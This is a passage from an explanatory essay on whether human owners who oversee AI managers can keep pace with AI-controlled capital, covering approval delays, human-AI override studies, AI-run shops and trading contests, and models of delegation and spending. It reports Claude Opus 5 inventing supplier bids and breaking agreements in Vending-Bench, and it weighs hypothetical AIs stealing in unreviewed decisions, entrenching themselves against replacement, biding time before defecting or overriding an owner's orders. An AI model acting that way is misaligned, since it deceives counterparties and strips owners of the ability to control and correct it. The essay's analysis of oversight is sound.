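The owner therefore still has to decide on large, hard-to-undo actions before they happen. Pan's example is a large transfer to a new counterparty (the other party to a deal). He would also have people review suspected fraud and rejected loans, but not an agent that assembles documents within tight limits. The owner would probably also decide on any change to the AI's own permissions, because an AI that could widen them could remove her other checks. She also has to set the fund's aims herself, though she needn't do so often.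 In some places the law may require a human signature, which an AI reviewer couldn't provide.

Waiting for a human owner to decide costs little if it happens rarely. Suppose an owner makes ten such decisions a year, and each leaves a tenth of her fund idle for two days. She loses two days' growth on the whole fund, which at 12% a year is less than 0.07 percentage points. She would lose more if sellers refused to wait for her, or if most of the fund's profit came from large decisions that had to be made within hours.

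### Delays that AI-controlled capital also faces

An AI that needs no approval from an owner still has to wait for concrete to set, officials to issue permits, other firms to sign contracts and customers to buy. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need time to find and adopt them. If adoption is slow, an AI-controlled firm would have trouble selling new products quickly too.

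The owner's approvals matter less when both funds also face other delays. Suppose each factory also needs a permit that takes 180 days. The cycle then takes 271 days without the owner's approvals and 277 with them, so the approvals lower her growth rate by about 2% instead of 6%. If the return on each factory is unchanged, both funds also grow more slowly, and the gap in annual growth caused by oversight falls from 0.7 percentage points to less than 0.1.

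AI-controlled capital could face delays of its own. A bank might refuse to open an account until it found a legally responsible human, or a supplier might want payment in advance from a customer it couldn't sue. These delays would offset some of the time lost waiting for a human owner's decisions, and might exceed it for as long as AI systems lack legal standing.

The gap would widen if the shared delays shrank while people took just as long to decide. In the original factory example, a gap of 0.7 points would take AI-controlled capital from 1% of all wealth to half in about 620 years. If robots and better planning cut the whole cycle by 90%, to 9.1 days, and each factory still earned the same return, the fund would grow at about 120% a year without approvals. Six days of waiting would reduce this to about 72%. With that 48-point gap, AI-controlled capital would go from 1% of all wealth to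 half in under ten years.

Returns would probably fall long before a fund could grow at 120% a year for a decade, since even a well-run factory needs land, materials and buyers. Human owners would also have a strong reason to require their approval for fewer decisions as their losses from delays grew. But in a faster economy, even an owner who made only a few decisions would have to make them more quickly. If most other firms were run by AI, they might prefer partners who could agree to a contract in minutes, and the owner could lose deals that an AI-controlled fund would win.

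## Delegation: when human intervention helps, and what an owner keeps by stepping back

An owner who loses too much by making her AI wait for approval can let it make more decisions without asking her. Whether she should depends on how her reviews affect its decisions. Reviews may be worth the delay if she usually catches mistakes, but if she usually replaces good decisions with worse ones, she loses money from both the delay and the worse decisions.

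### Do people improve an AI's decisions?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

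| What the researchers compared | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, only where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, only where the AI beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last row applies to an owner whose AI invests better than she does. She would get higher returns with the AI's help than by investing alone, but the highest returns would come from letting the AI invest without her intervention.

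In over 95% of these systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. One group of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers 69%. So for every 100 reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to trust it. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference on average. An owner might therefore not veto trades much better if the AI explained each one.

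These experiments used older AI systems, and their results varied widely for reasons the researchers mostly couldn't identify. The experiments also measured things like accuracy, whereas an investor cares about money. An owner who wrongly blocks twenty small purchases can still end up with more money if she also blocks one fraudulent takeover.

The type of task mattered too. Combining people and AI lowered performance when the task was to choose among fixed options (−0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (+0.19), but the true effect could easily be zero. Only three experiments divided the job between people and AI in advance. Their average result was slightly positive, but three experiments are too few to be reliable. If the pattern holds for investing, an owner should help write the plan and leave individual trades to the AI,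 without approving each one.

Managers who overrule a test in real hiring also seem to do badly. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online questionnaire rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and hiring managers could ignore the rating. The study counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone and left a better-rated applicant from the same pool without a job. On average, managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

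Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with jobs 6% to 7% shorter for each standard deviation increase in the exception rate. Early departures were expensive for the firms, because the first weeks were paid training and half of the workers left within 99 days. Applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red-rated applicants who had been chosen ahead of them. In the firms that measured output, the exceptions didn't bring in faster workers either.

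This wasn't an experiment, and Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers. Some exceptions may have happened because green applicants turned down offers, although the result held up in pools with plenty of green applicants. The managers were also employees who weren't risking their own money, so an owner might be more careful. She might also knowingly accept a lower return for something she likes better, which isn't a mistake.

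An owner can find out whether her overrides help by having her AI keep a second set of accounts, showing what the fund would be worth if she had never intervened. For small, frequent decisions, a few hundred vetoes might be enough to tell. Large decisions, where her intervention could matter most, are too rare to test this way.

### Shops run by AI

Trials in which an AI runs a business show what human help it still needs. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

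Claudius lost money. It did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It gave discounts to customers who pressed for them. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius said it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius could not pay for anything itself, so every purchase had to go through a human. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and stopped some bad deals. When Claudius was about to agree a fixed price for a large quantity of onions to be bought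 in January, an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and it tripled refunds. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. An owner might use an AI reviewer to save time, but one built on the same model as the manager may approve the manager's mistakes.

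It's hard to say how much the humans contributed to the improvement, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed, and the staff had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

In 2026, Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and turn a profit. Co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the company's AI-run businesses as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). But SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reported that people signed the lease and helped with permits, and that Andon Labs employs the staff and steps in when necessary.

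Luna, an AI agent managing a shop, had lost $62,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. It had approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop, and had excused 27 late arrivals. One employee said she had to "boss the boss" and that Luna forgot things. The loss doesn't prove that a human would have done better, because the rent is $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), and the founders weren't aiming for retail margins.

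The company's café in Stockholm made mistakes that were easier to prevent, since an owner could have caught them by glancing at the invoices. Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, hired the baristas and arranged the electricity, the internet connection and a permit for outdoor seating. But it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu required. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, though part of that went to setting up. An Andon Labs employee blamed the AI's limited memory, saying that once an old order dropped out of the text the AI could take in at one time, it forgot having placed the order.

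### Trading accounts and simulated businesses

An AI that trades shares or currencies doesn't need people to do physical work for it. In autumn 2025, the research lab Nof1 ran a trading contest called Alpha Arena. Nof1 wrote in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that it wanted to know whether a language model could trade systematically with minimal guidance. Six models each received $10,000 and the same instructions, and traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*.

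Four of the six AI models in the trading tournament lost money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances of $12,231 for the winner, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max, and $4,126 for the worst performer, OpenAI's GPT-5. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* lists the same winner but different losses for the others. By either account, the six models together lost between 28% and 30% of their money. ForkLog reported that in a later round with American shares, only one model was in profit on 8 December.

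Nof1 said trading costs dominated the early results because the models traded too often and fees consumed their small gains. A human owner could have capped the number of trades without reviewing any of them. But a cap might not have been enough, since Claude made only 38 trades, compared with Gemini's 238, and still lost about $3,100 by Benzinga's figures. Two weeks is also too short to distinguish poor judgement from bad luck.

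Newer models have done better in simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, an AI runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported scores of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a version where three models competed, though the two versions' scores aren't strictly comparable.

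Some of the newer model's methods would worry an owner. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that it invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival AIs and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The models had no human supervision, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), and were told to make more money than the others. A human reviewer who stopped the frauds would probably have lowered the final balance. In a real business, the same reviewer might have saved the owner from a lawsuit, a cost the simulated balance doesn't include.

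None of these trials compared an AI working alone with the same AI under a human who could overrule it. A better trial would run many copies of one shop, with the owner having to approve every decision in some, only large purchases in others, and nothing in the rest. The differences in profit between these groups would measure what her approvals were worth.

### How much should an owner review?

Less review means less waiting and fewer mistaken overrides, but it leaves more room for the agency costs described earlier. A simple model shows how an owner might balance the two. Let k be the share of decisions she reviews, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Suppose that reviewing everything would cost her 2 percentage points of return a year, after subtracting the value of the honest mistakes she catches. Suppose also that reviewing nothing would leave an agency loss of 4 points. Her total cost is

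cost = 2k + 4(1 − k)²

The loss grows with the square of the share she leaves unreviewed, because she reviews the most dangerous decisions first. She loses 0.04 points if she leaves a tenth of the decisions unreviewed, and a full point if she leaves half.

Reviewing slightly more costs her 2 points per unit of k and saves her 8(1 − k). The two are equal when 1 − k is 0.25, so she does best by reviewing 75% of decisions. Review then costs her 1.5 points and agency losses cost her 0.25, for a total of 1.75.

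With a more loyal AI, the agency loss might be only (1 − k)² points. Increasing k would then save 2(1 − k) points per unit, which is never more than the 2 points per unit that review costs. The owner does best to review nothing and accept a loss of 1 point.

In general, if full review costs c points and no review leaves an agency loss of a points, she should review nothing when a is at most c/2. Otherwise,

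best k = 1 − c/(2a)

lowest cost = c − c²/(4a)

| Agency loss with no review (points a year) | Best share to review, if full review costs 2 points | Total cost (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 75% | 1.75 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.9 |

The total never exceeds 2 points, because she can always review everything. This limit makes even a very disloyal AI look affordable, but it assumes that a reviewer spots every bad decision she checks. An owner who can't follow her AI's reasoning would pay for the review and still lose much of the money.

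She also has to guess how loyal her AI is. If she believes the possible loss is 1 point when it is really 4, she reviews nothing and loses 4 points, which is 2.25 more than necessary. If she believes it is 4 points when it is really 1, she reviews 75% of decisions and loses about 1.56 points, which is only 0.56 more than necessary. In this example, trusting the AI too much therefore costs her four times as much as trusting it too little. Even if she saw a 10% chance that the possible loss was 4 points rather than 1, she should review about 23% of its decisions.

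Two changes to the model matter more than its exact numbers. One is to assume that the AI wants to steal and knows which decisions its owner will skip. It could then do all its stealing in those decisions, and she would lose 4 points unless she reviewed everything. She would have to pay for full review or choose which decisions to check in a way the AI can't predict.

The other is the cost of review. If a faster economy raised the cost of full review from 2 points to 8, an owner facing an agency loss of 4 points would do best to stop reviewing altogether, even if she trusted her AI no more than before. Someone looking only at how freely owners delegate might wrongly conclude that AI had become trustworthy.

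### An AI that respects its owner's mistakes

In the comments on Christiano's post about strategy-stealing, Wei Dai argued that an AI's deference puts its human owner at a disadvantage. A corrigible AI lets its owner correct it and respects her wishes even when it might have chosen differently. But people make many mistakes compared with an ideal planner who knows what they really want. An AI that respects those mistakes will do much worse than one that corrects for them, and unaligned AIs can exploit them. Dai counted among these mistakes the inability to understand a complex strategy, which may lead an owner to forbid her AI to use it.

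Christiano answered that the owner's instruction can be very broad, something more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". If an owner who gives the broad instruction is wrong about car companies, the mistake does her no harm, because she leaves that judgement to the AI.

Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writing had used much narrower examples, such as an AI that learns its user wants an appointment on Tuesday. He suspected that the argument relied on narrow wishes to show that the AI was safe and on broad ones to show that it could keep up with competitors. An AI that only books appointments is easy to supervise but wouldn't match an unaligned investor. One that gathers influence might, but it is much harder to supervise.

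Christiano said the narrow examples described steps in training. The AI that people would finally use would learn from an even more capable AI, and would know as much as any unaligned AI about which resources were worth having. It would also follow what its owner would want after reflection. He thought it had to, because people can't always tell whether they are in control of a situation, so an AI that keeps them in control has to serve a preference they would have if they understood the situation better.

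This left other readers unsure what would happen when an owner's current wishes conflicted with what she would want on reflection. Suppose the woman with the $100 million fund orders her AI not to sell her railway shares, and it predicts that she would agree to the sale if she thought about it for a year. She may lose money if it obeys her, as Dai feared, but if it sells anyway, she has lost the power to stop it. Christiano thought such conflicts shouldn't normally arise if the AI was well calibrated and understood people. If it did decide not to defer, he wrote, "we should expect it to be right on average". But an owner can't tell whether her AI meets those conditions just from the fact that it disobeyed her.

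Dai's objection applies most to an owner who intervenes constantly, and less to one who gives a broad instruction and keeps a veto that she rarely uses. In the delegation model, her mistaken overrides are part of the cost of review, so she can avoid most of them by reviewing less. Reviewing less doesn't protect her from a mistake in the broad instruction, because the AI would carry it out everywhere. In the vending-machine simulation, the models had a broad goal, and Claude Opus 5 pursued it by making false bids.

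### Formal and real authority

An owner can keep the right to make every decision while someone else makes almost all of them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In the paper's model, a principal and an agent look for a good project among many, most of which look alike until someone studies them. If the principal learns enough, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent does, she accepts the agent's proposal because it is better than choosing blindly.

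Let E be the probability that the principal learns enough to choose for herself, and e the probability that the agent does. Let B be the value to her of her favourite project, and α the average fraction of B that she gets from the agent's favourite. Leaving aside the cost of gathering information, her expected benefit is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

The agent has real authority in a fraction (1 − E) × e of cases.

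Suppose an owner's best investment plan would earn 12% a year, and her AI always finds the plan it prefers, which earns her 90% as much. If she understands the choices half the time and the AI effectively decides the rest, she can expect 11.4%. If the choices become so complex that she understands only 1% of them, she can expect about 10.8%. Her return falls by only about 0.6 percentage points while the AI's share of decisions rises from 50% to 99%, so she couldn't tell from her bank statement that control had shifted.

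She would notice a change in the AI's aims, but perhaps too late. If its favourite plans began to give her only half of what the best plan would, her return would fall to about 6% at 1% understanding and to 9% at 50%. An owner who has stopped understanding the decisions depends almost entirely on α, which she can hardly measure.

Aghion and Tirole also found that a principal who interferes less may get more initiative, because agents who expect to be overruled have less reason to look for good projects. An owner gets this benefit from an AI only if the AI puts in less effort when it expects a veto.

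An owner who tells an AI to acquire flexible influence therefore gives it nearly all real authority over how to invest. She may still control her capital, just as a patient can delegate an operation without directing the surgeon's scalpel. That depends on what she can enforce without understanding the AI's plans.

### What an owner can enforce

An owner who lets an AI trade without her approval can still set the fund's aims, withdraw money and replace the manager. But the fund stays human-directed only if these powers work when she uses them.

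An owner's aims are the hardest to enforce. "Make as much money as you can" is easy to score but permits things she may not want. "Stay within the law, and keep me able to change my mind" is closer to what she wants, but she can't tell from an account balance whether the AI has complied. Limits that someone else can check, such as a list of countries or a maximum debt, are more useful.

Withdrawals are easier to test because the owner doesn't have to judge the investment strategy. If she asks for $5 million, she can see whether it reaches an account that the AI can't touch. But a disloyal manager could reliably pay small sums for years to keep her confidence, just as a fraudulent fund pays early investors. To learn whether she could recover most of her money, she would occasionally have to withdraw a large part of it, or have an outside custodian hold the assets. A delay isn't proof of theft,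 since an honest AI might need time to sell a factory.

An owner can replace an AI manager only if a successor can run the fund. An AI could make itself hard to replace without breaking any rule, by building a business whose contracts and machinery only it understands. A newer copy of the same model might be easy to install but would probably share the old one's faults, as Seymour Cash shared Claudius's. An owner who wants a real alternative should keep an AI manager from another developer informed enough to take over, and occasionally let it do so.

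These powers are fairly cheap to keep. Suppose the woman holds 5% of her fund in assets she can sell at once, and they earn 4% instead of 12%, which costs her 0.4 points a year. If she also changes managers every two years and each change costs 0.2% of the fund, she loses another 0.1 points. The total of half a point is well below the 1.5 points she would lose by reviewing 75% of decisions. An AI-controlled fund would also need some cash in reserve and have to change models now and then, so only part of the half point would count towards the growth gap. Withdrawing money or replacing the manager limits how long agency losses last, but doesn't prevent them before she acts.

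### The pressure to step back further

Mowshowitz expects the best returns to go to AIs instructed to seek them, and a human owner can instruct her AI to do the same. But she usually adds conditions, such as keeping her informed, holding cash for her or avoiding strategies she finds repugnant. These conditions can't raise the highest return available, and they may lower it. She loses nothing if the best strategy meets them anyway, but if nobody could explain that strategy to her in time, insisting on an explanation would leave her with a less profitable one.

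Competition among human owners could therefore favour those who check their AIs least. In the delegation example, an owner who reviews nothing loses 1 point a year, while a neighbour with a less loyal AI loses 1.75 points. If they are otherwise identical, the first is about 45% richer than the second after 50 years. She can do without reviews because her AI is more loyal. But an owner who needed checks could also get ahead for a while by dropping them, if her AI waited until it controlled more money before taking any.

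Over time, more human wealth would then belong to people who exercise little real authority over it. This would be harmless if their AIs were loyal and the owners could still withdraw their money or replace the AIs. If the owners had lost those powers without noticing, their money would already be AI-controlled capital, even though they still legally owned it. They would have matched the returns of AI-controlled capital by turning their own wealth into it. Mowshowitz's prediction that AIs end up in control of the capital could come true this way even if the law never allowed AIs to own any.

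To prevent this, Millidge argues in the essay on capital ownership that humanity should keep a monopoly on coherent long-term agency, meaning the ability to pursue distant goals consistently and independently. People could still use AI agents for short, limited tasks, such as automating a business process or organising an event. They would not build agents that could copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs indefinitely without human direction. He suggests that governments require a human in the loop, or at least systems that humans can audit and control.

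He thinks this is practical because companies have little economic reason to build independent long-term agents when agents that follow instructions are more useful. A reader of the essay disagreed, pointing out that an employee who can work steadily towards a distant goal is worth more than one who can't. Evidence from current systems seems to support the reader, at least on long-term skill. Andon Labs designed Vending-Bench 2 to test whether an AI can stay reliable for a simulated year, and scores have risen quickly. The café's agent wasted money because it couldn't remember its own orders, which gives developers a commercial reason to improve long-term memory. But an agent can be good at long-term work and still pursue only its owner's goals, so demand for that skill doesn't imply demand for independent agents. This distinction is difficult to regulate because a company would build both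 kinds of agent with much the same technology.

Such a rule would cost human owners more in a faster economy. Suppose the law made every owner review at least half of her AI's decisions. With the earlier figures, an owner with the more loyal AI would lose 1.25 points a year instead of 1, and an owner with the less loyal one would already be reviewing more than the law required. Losing the extra quarter of a point might be reasonable if it kept most AI systems from controlling capital at all. But if a faster economy raised the cost of full review to 8 points, the owner with the more loyal AI would lose 4.25 points instead of 1. She would then have a strong reason to approve decisions without reading them, which would satisfy the law but leave real authority with the AI.

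Millidge doesn't expect the monopoly to last. He thinks AI systems will probably escape human direction eventually, through research, malicious use or gradual pressure for more autonomy. The aim is to delay this until people can merge with AI and no longer have to compete with it as outsiders.

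## Human consumption, saving and risk-taking

Human owners' wealth could grow more slowly than AI-controlled capital because people spend money on themselves and often prefer safer investments. This could happen even if they lost nothing to disloyal managers or slow approvals and earned the same returns as AI-controlled capital on the same investments.

In his post on strategy-stealing, Christiano accepts that people who care less than average about the long term will have less influence over it. He thinks this might give unaligned AI a "one-time advantage" but would leave the rest of his argument intact. Suppose humans hold 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI holds 1%, but humans devote only a tenth of their share to the distant future. That puts 9.9% of the world's resources up against the AI's 1%, so the AI may end up with about 9% of the long-run influence.

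Wei Dai called this answer too glib and wasn't sure that the advantage would come only once. Even if it did, he wrote, humans could lose much of the future's potential value and might come to wish, on reflection, that they had given the long term more weight. Christiano replied that he did worry about people who don't understand or care about the distant future.

AI-controlled capital gains its advantage only once if human owners divide their wealth at the start, using up nine tenths and never touching the rest. The untouched tenth then grows as fast as the AI's wealth. But most owners live off a single fund and decide each year how much to withdraw, so the result depends on their withdrawal rule.

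### Four ways to live off a fund

Suppose a fund of 100 earns 30% a year and its owner spends 3 at the end of every year. She could put 10 in a separate account, where a 30% return would pay for her spending forever, and leave the other 90 to grow. In the long run she therefore has 90% of what she would have had without spending. At a 5% return the separate account has to hold 60, so she ends up with 40%. In both cases she loses a fixed share of her wealth, which fits Christiano's idea of a one-time advantage, and her fund eventually grows as fast as one with no withdrawals.

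If her spending starts at C and rises by a rate g each year, while a fund of size W earns a higher rate r, the share she keeps in the long run is

share kept = 1 − C / (W × (r − g))

The woman with the $100 million fund could spend $3 million in the first year and 2% more each year after that. At a 12% return, she would have 70% as much as if she had spent nothing.

She does much worse if she spends 3% of the fund's current value at the end of each year, because this multiplies her wealth by an extra 0.97 every year. After 50 years she has 22% of what she would have had without this spending, and after 100 years about 5%. These percentages are the same whether the fund earns 5% or 30%.

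An owner could also spend a fixed share of her investment income. This works like the leak to AI managers described earlier, except that she spends the money herself.

| Spending rule, for a fund of 100 | Wealth after 50 years at a 5% return, compared with no spending | The same at a 30% return | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a year | 45% | 90% | 40% or 90% |
| 3 in the first year, rising by 2% a year | 23% | 89% | Zero or 89% |
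| 3% of the fund each year | 22% | 22% | Zero |
| 40% of each year's income | 38% | 0.8% | Zero |

Faster growth helps owners whose spending rises slowly and badly hurts those who spend a share of their income. Christiano's claim holds only if human spending keeps falling as a share of human wealth. If humans spent 3% of their wealth every year and the AI spent nothing, humans would have a tenth of what they would have had without spending after about 76 years, and they would keep falling behind.

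### How the rich save

The rich matter most here because they own most of the capital. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, found that American households with higher lifetime incomes save a considerably larger fraction of what they earn. Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich* reports that the saving rate of top earners is 10 to 20 percentage points higher than that of the bottom 90% of people born in the same years.

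Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025), in *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, say earlier studies disagree on whether the rich save a larger share of their income, with some finding that saving rates hardly change with income. Rising asset prices, rather than lower spending, may explain why the rich hold more wealth. When the researchers excluded accumulated capital gains, the top tenth of earners still had unusually high wealth relative to their lifetime earnings, according to the Boston Fed's summary of the paper. The ratio was flat over most of the distribution.

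These studies measure saving at today's returns, so they can't show which spending rule people would follow at higher returns. A household that lives off its investments, earns 5% on them and saves 60% of that income spends 2% of its wealth a year. If returns rose to 30% and it still saved 60% of its income, it would spend 12% of its wealth a year.

Economists' standard model predicts that many people would do something like this. In the model, a household spends this share of its wealth each year:

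consumption rate = r − (r − ρ)/γ

r is the return, and ρ is the household's impatience, the return it needs before it will put off spending. γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its appeal. If γ is 1, doubling the household's spending halves the value of another dollar to it, and if γ is 2, doubling cuts that value to a quarter. If ρ is 3% and γ is 1, the household spends 3% of its wealth at any return. If γ is 2 instead, it spends 4% when the return is 5% and 16.5% when the return is 30%. It spends more at the higher return because it expects to be far richer in ten years anyway, so it has little reason to cut spending now.

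The richest people don't seem to fit this model very well. *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* argues that their saving makes no sense if they want wealth only for their own future consumption or their heirs'. Its simplest explanation is that they want wealth for its own sake, or for the power and status it brings. Such an owner might let her fund grow without spending much more, as in the first two rows of the table. But her spending would have to grow more slowly than her fund for as long as the competition lasted, and a saving rate 10 or 20 percentage points above average doesn't come close to proving that it would.

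The return that matters is also net of depreciation, the value that assets lose as they wear out or become obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30% of their value a year, compared with the old rule of thumb of 5% to 10% for capital. If a data centre earned 35% before depreciation and lost 30%, its owner would be in the 5% case, where even fixed spending is expensive. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Albrecht (2026) adds that savers stop accumulating once the net return falls below the rate they require to put off spending, perhaps 3% to 5%. He assumes that people don't get more patient as they get richer, but acknowledges that they might.

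### Heirs and foundations

A frugal owner's heirs may be less careful. Trammell and Patel write that rich families have periodically splurged their fortunes, and that after full automation this would be the only limit on how large a fortune could grow relative to others. Today the heirs of a spendthrift can rebuild some of the wealth by working, but if wages were a negligible part of income, they could essentially never catch up. If one generation in each century spent half the family's capital and the others spent none, that alone would lower the capital's average annual growth by about 0.7 percentage points.

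Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that around half of inherited wealth is money its owners had planned to spend if they lived longer. They conclude that people care less about what they leave behind than about their own future spending.

Foundations don't die, but the law usually makes them spend. In the United States the minimum is 5% of assets a year, though foundations can largely get around it. Trammell and Patel expect this minimum to become "close to meaningless" if returns rise to many times 5%. A foundation that earned 30% and paid out 5% would still grow by 25%, but it would shrink relative to an AI-controlled fund that earned the same return and spent nothing. The fund would grow 5 points a year faster at any return, and a gap of that size would take AI-controlled capital from 1% of all wealth to half in 92 years.

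### What an AI would spend

An AI-controlled fund has to pay for electricity, chips and repairs. These are operating costs, not consumption, and a human-directed fund that runs the same AI pays them too, so they don't affect the gap in growth between the two. An AI consumes when it spends on its final aims, as Guive's AI does when it buys paperclips. The same purchase could be either, depending on its purpose. Chips are an operating cost when they run a trading model, but they are consumption when an AI uses them to run extra copies of itself simply because it wants more copies to exist.

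Some AI wants may be cheap to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares them to human hunger, which people can now satisfy at relatively little cost. An AI with $100 million that wanted only $10,000 worth of something each year would consume 0.01% of its wealth a year. It might reinvest the rest, or it might have no further use for money and stop trying to earn any.

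How much an AI saves depends more on when it wants its goal met than on what the goal costs. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist eventually should reinvest for as long as doing so lets it buy more of them later, while one that wants paperclips this year has no reason to wait. If an AI spent 6% of its fund a year and a patient human spent 2% of hers, then at equal returns its fund would grow 4 percentage points a year more slowly. At that gap, an AI that started with 1% of all wealth would have about 0.14% after 50 years.

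There seems to be no direct evidence about how patiently AI systems would manage their own money. The shops and trading accounts described earlier belonged to people, who had told the AI to make a profit. Training on tasks that last hours or days might give an AI short-term aims, but this is speculation.

But if AIs differ in patience, the patient ones will eventually hold most of the AIs' wealth. Suppose the AIs that control half of AI-controlled capital spend 6% of it a year, and the rest spend nothing. After 50 years, the second group's share has grown to 95% of the total, and average spending has fallen from 3% a year to 0.3%. The same happens among humans. If the owners of nine tenths of human wealth spend 3% of it a year and the owners of the other tenth spend 0.5%, the frugal group holds more than half of human wealth after a century. So the growth gap comes to depend on the most patient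 owners on each side. A few very frugal human dynasties might keep pace with AI-controlled capital even while most families fell far behind.

### The Kelly rule

In their essay, Trammell and Patel expect that once nearly all income comes from capital, almost everything will end up with owners who start out richest, save the most, can commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving, and invest roughly as the Kelly rule recommends.

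An investor who follows the Kelly rule risks the amount that makes the logarithm of her wealth grow fastest on average. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and she can bet any part of her wealth on heads at even money. For an even-money bet, the share of her wealth to stake is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, which is 20% on each toss.

| Share of wealth staked | Average gain per bet | Long-run growth per bet | $100 after 60 wins and 40 losses |
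|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $450 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 4% | 2.0% | $749 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | $78 |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin | $0 |

The average gain keeps rising with the stake, but wealth grows fastest when the bettor stakes 20% of it each time. A bettor who stakes 40% each time gradually loses money, even though the bet is in her favour, because large losses take so long to win back.

For shares and similar assets, *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Processes* (2009) gives the best fraction to invest as

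(μ − r)/σ²

where μ is the asset's average return, r is now the return on a safe asset, and σ is the standard deviation of the risky one. If shares return 5 points a year more than the safe asset with a standard deviation of 20 points, the rule is to invest 125% of one's wealth by borrowing a little. A cautious owner who puts only half her money in shares grows about 1.1 points a year more slowly. This loss, which falls under the residual, is larger than the half point that the woman with the $100 million fund lost to agency costs. She could avoid it with a single instruction to her AI, but she would have to put up with much larger swings in her wealth.

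A small error in the inputs can be costly. An investor who thought the standard deviation was 14 points when it was really 20 would invest about 255% of her wealth, and her wealth would grow slightly more slowly than if she had held only the safe asset. The paper suggests that bubbles may form this way, when investors borrow more because markets have been calm. It also notes that taking more risk than the Kelly level improves the odds of being ahead in the short term.

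AI-controlled capital won't necessarily follow the Kelly rule either. An AI that values its millionth paperclip as much as its first, and cares only about the average outcome, would stake everything on every toss. After ten tosses, it would have a 0.6% chance of being 1,024 times richer and a 99.4% chance of having nothing. If a thousand such funds bet on separate coins, about six would survive, and together they would own about six times what the thousand funds started with. The combined wealth of a thousand Kelly funds would have grown by about half. But after another ten tosses, the funds that staked everything would probably all be gone.

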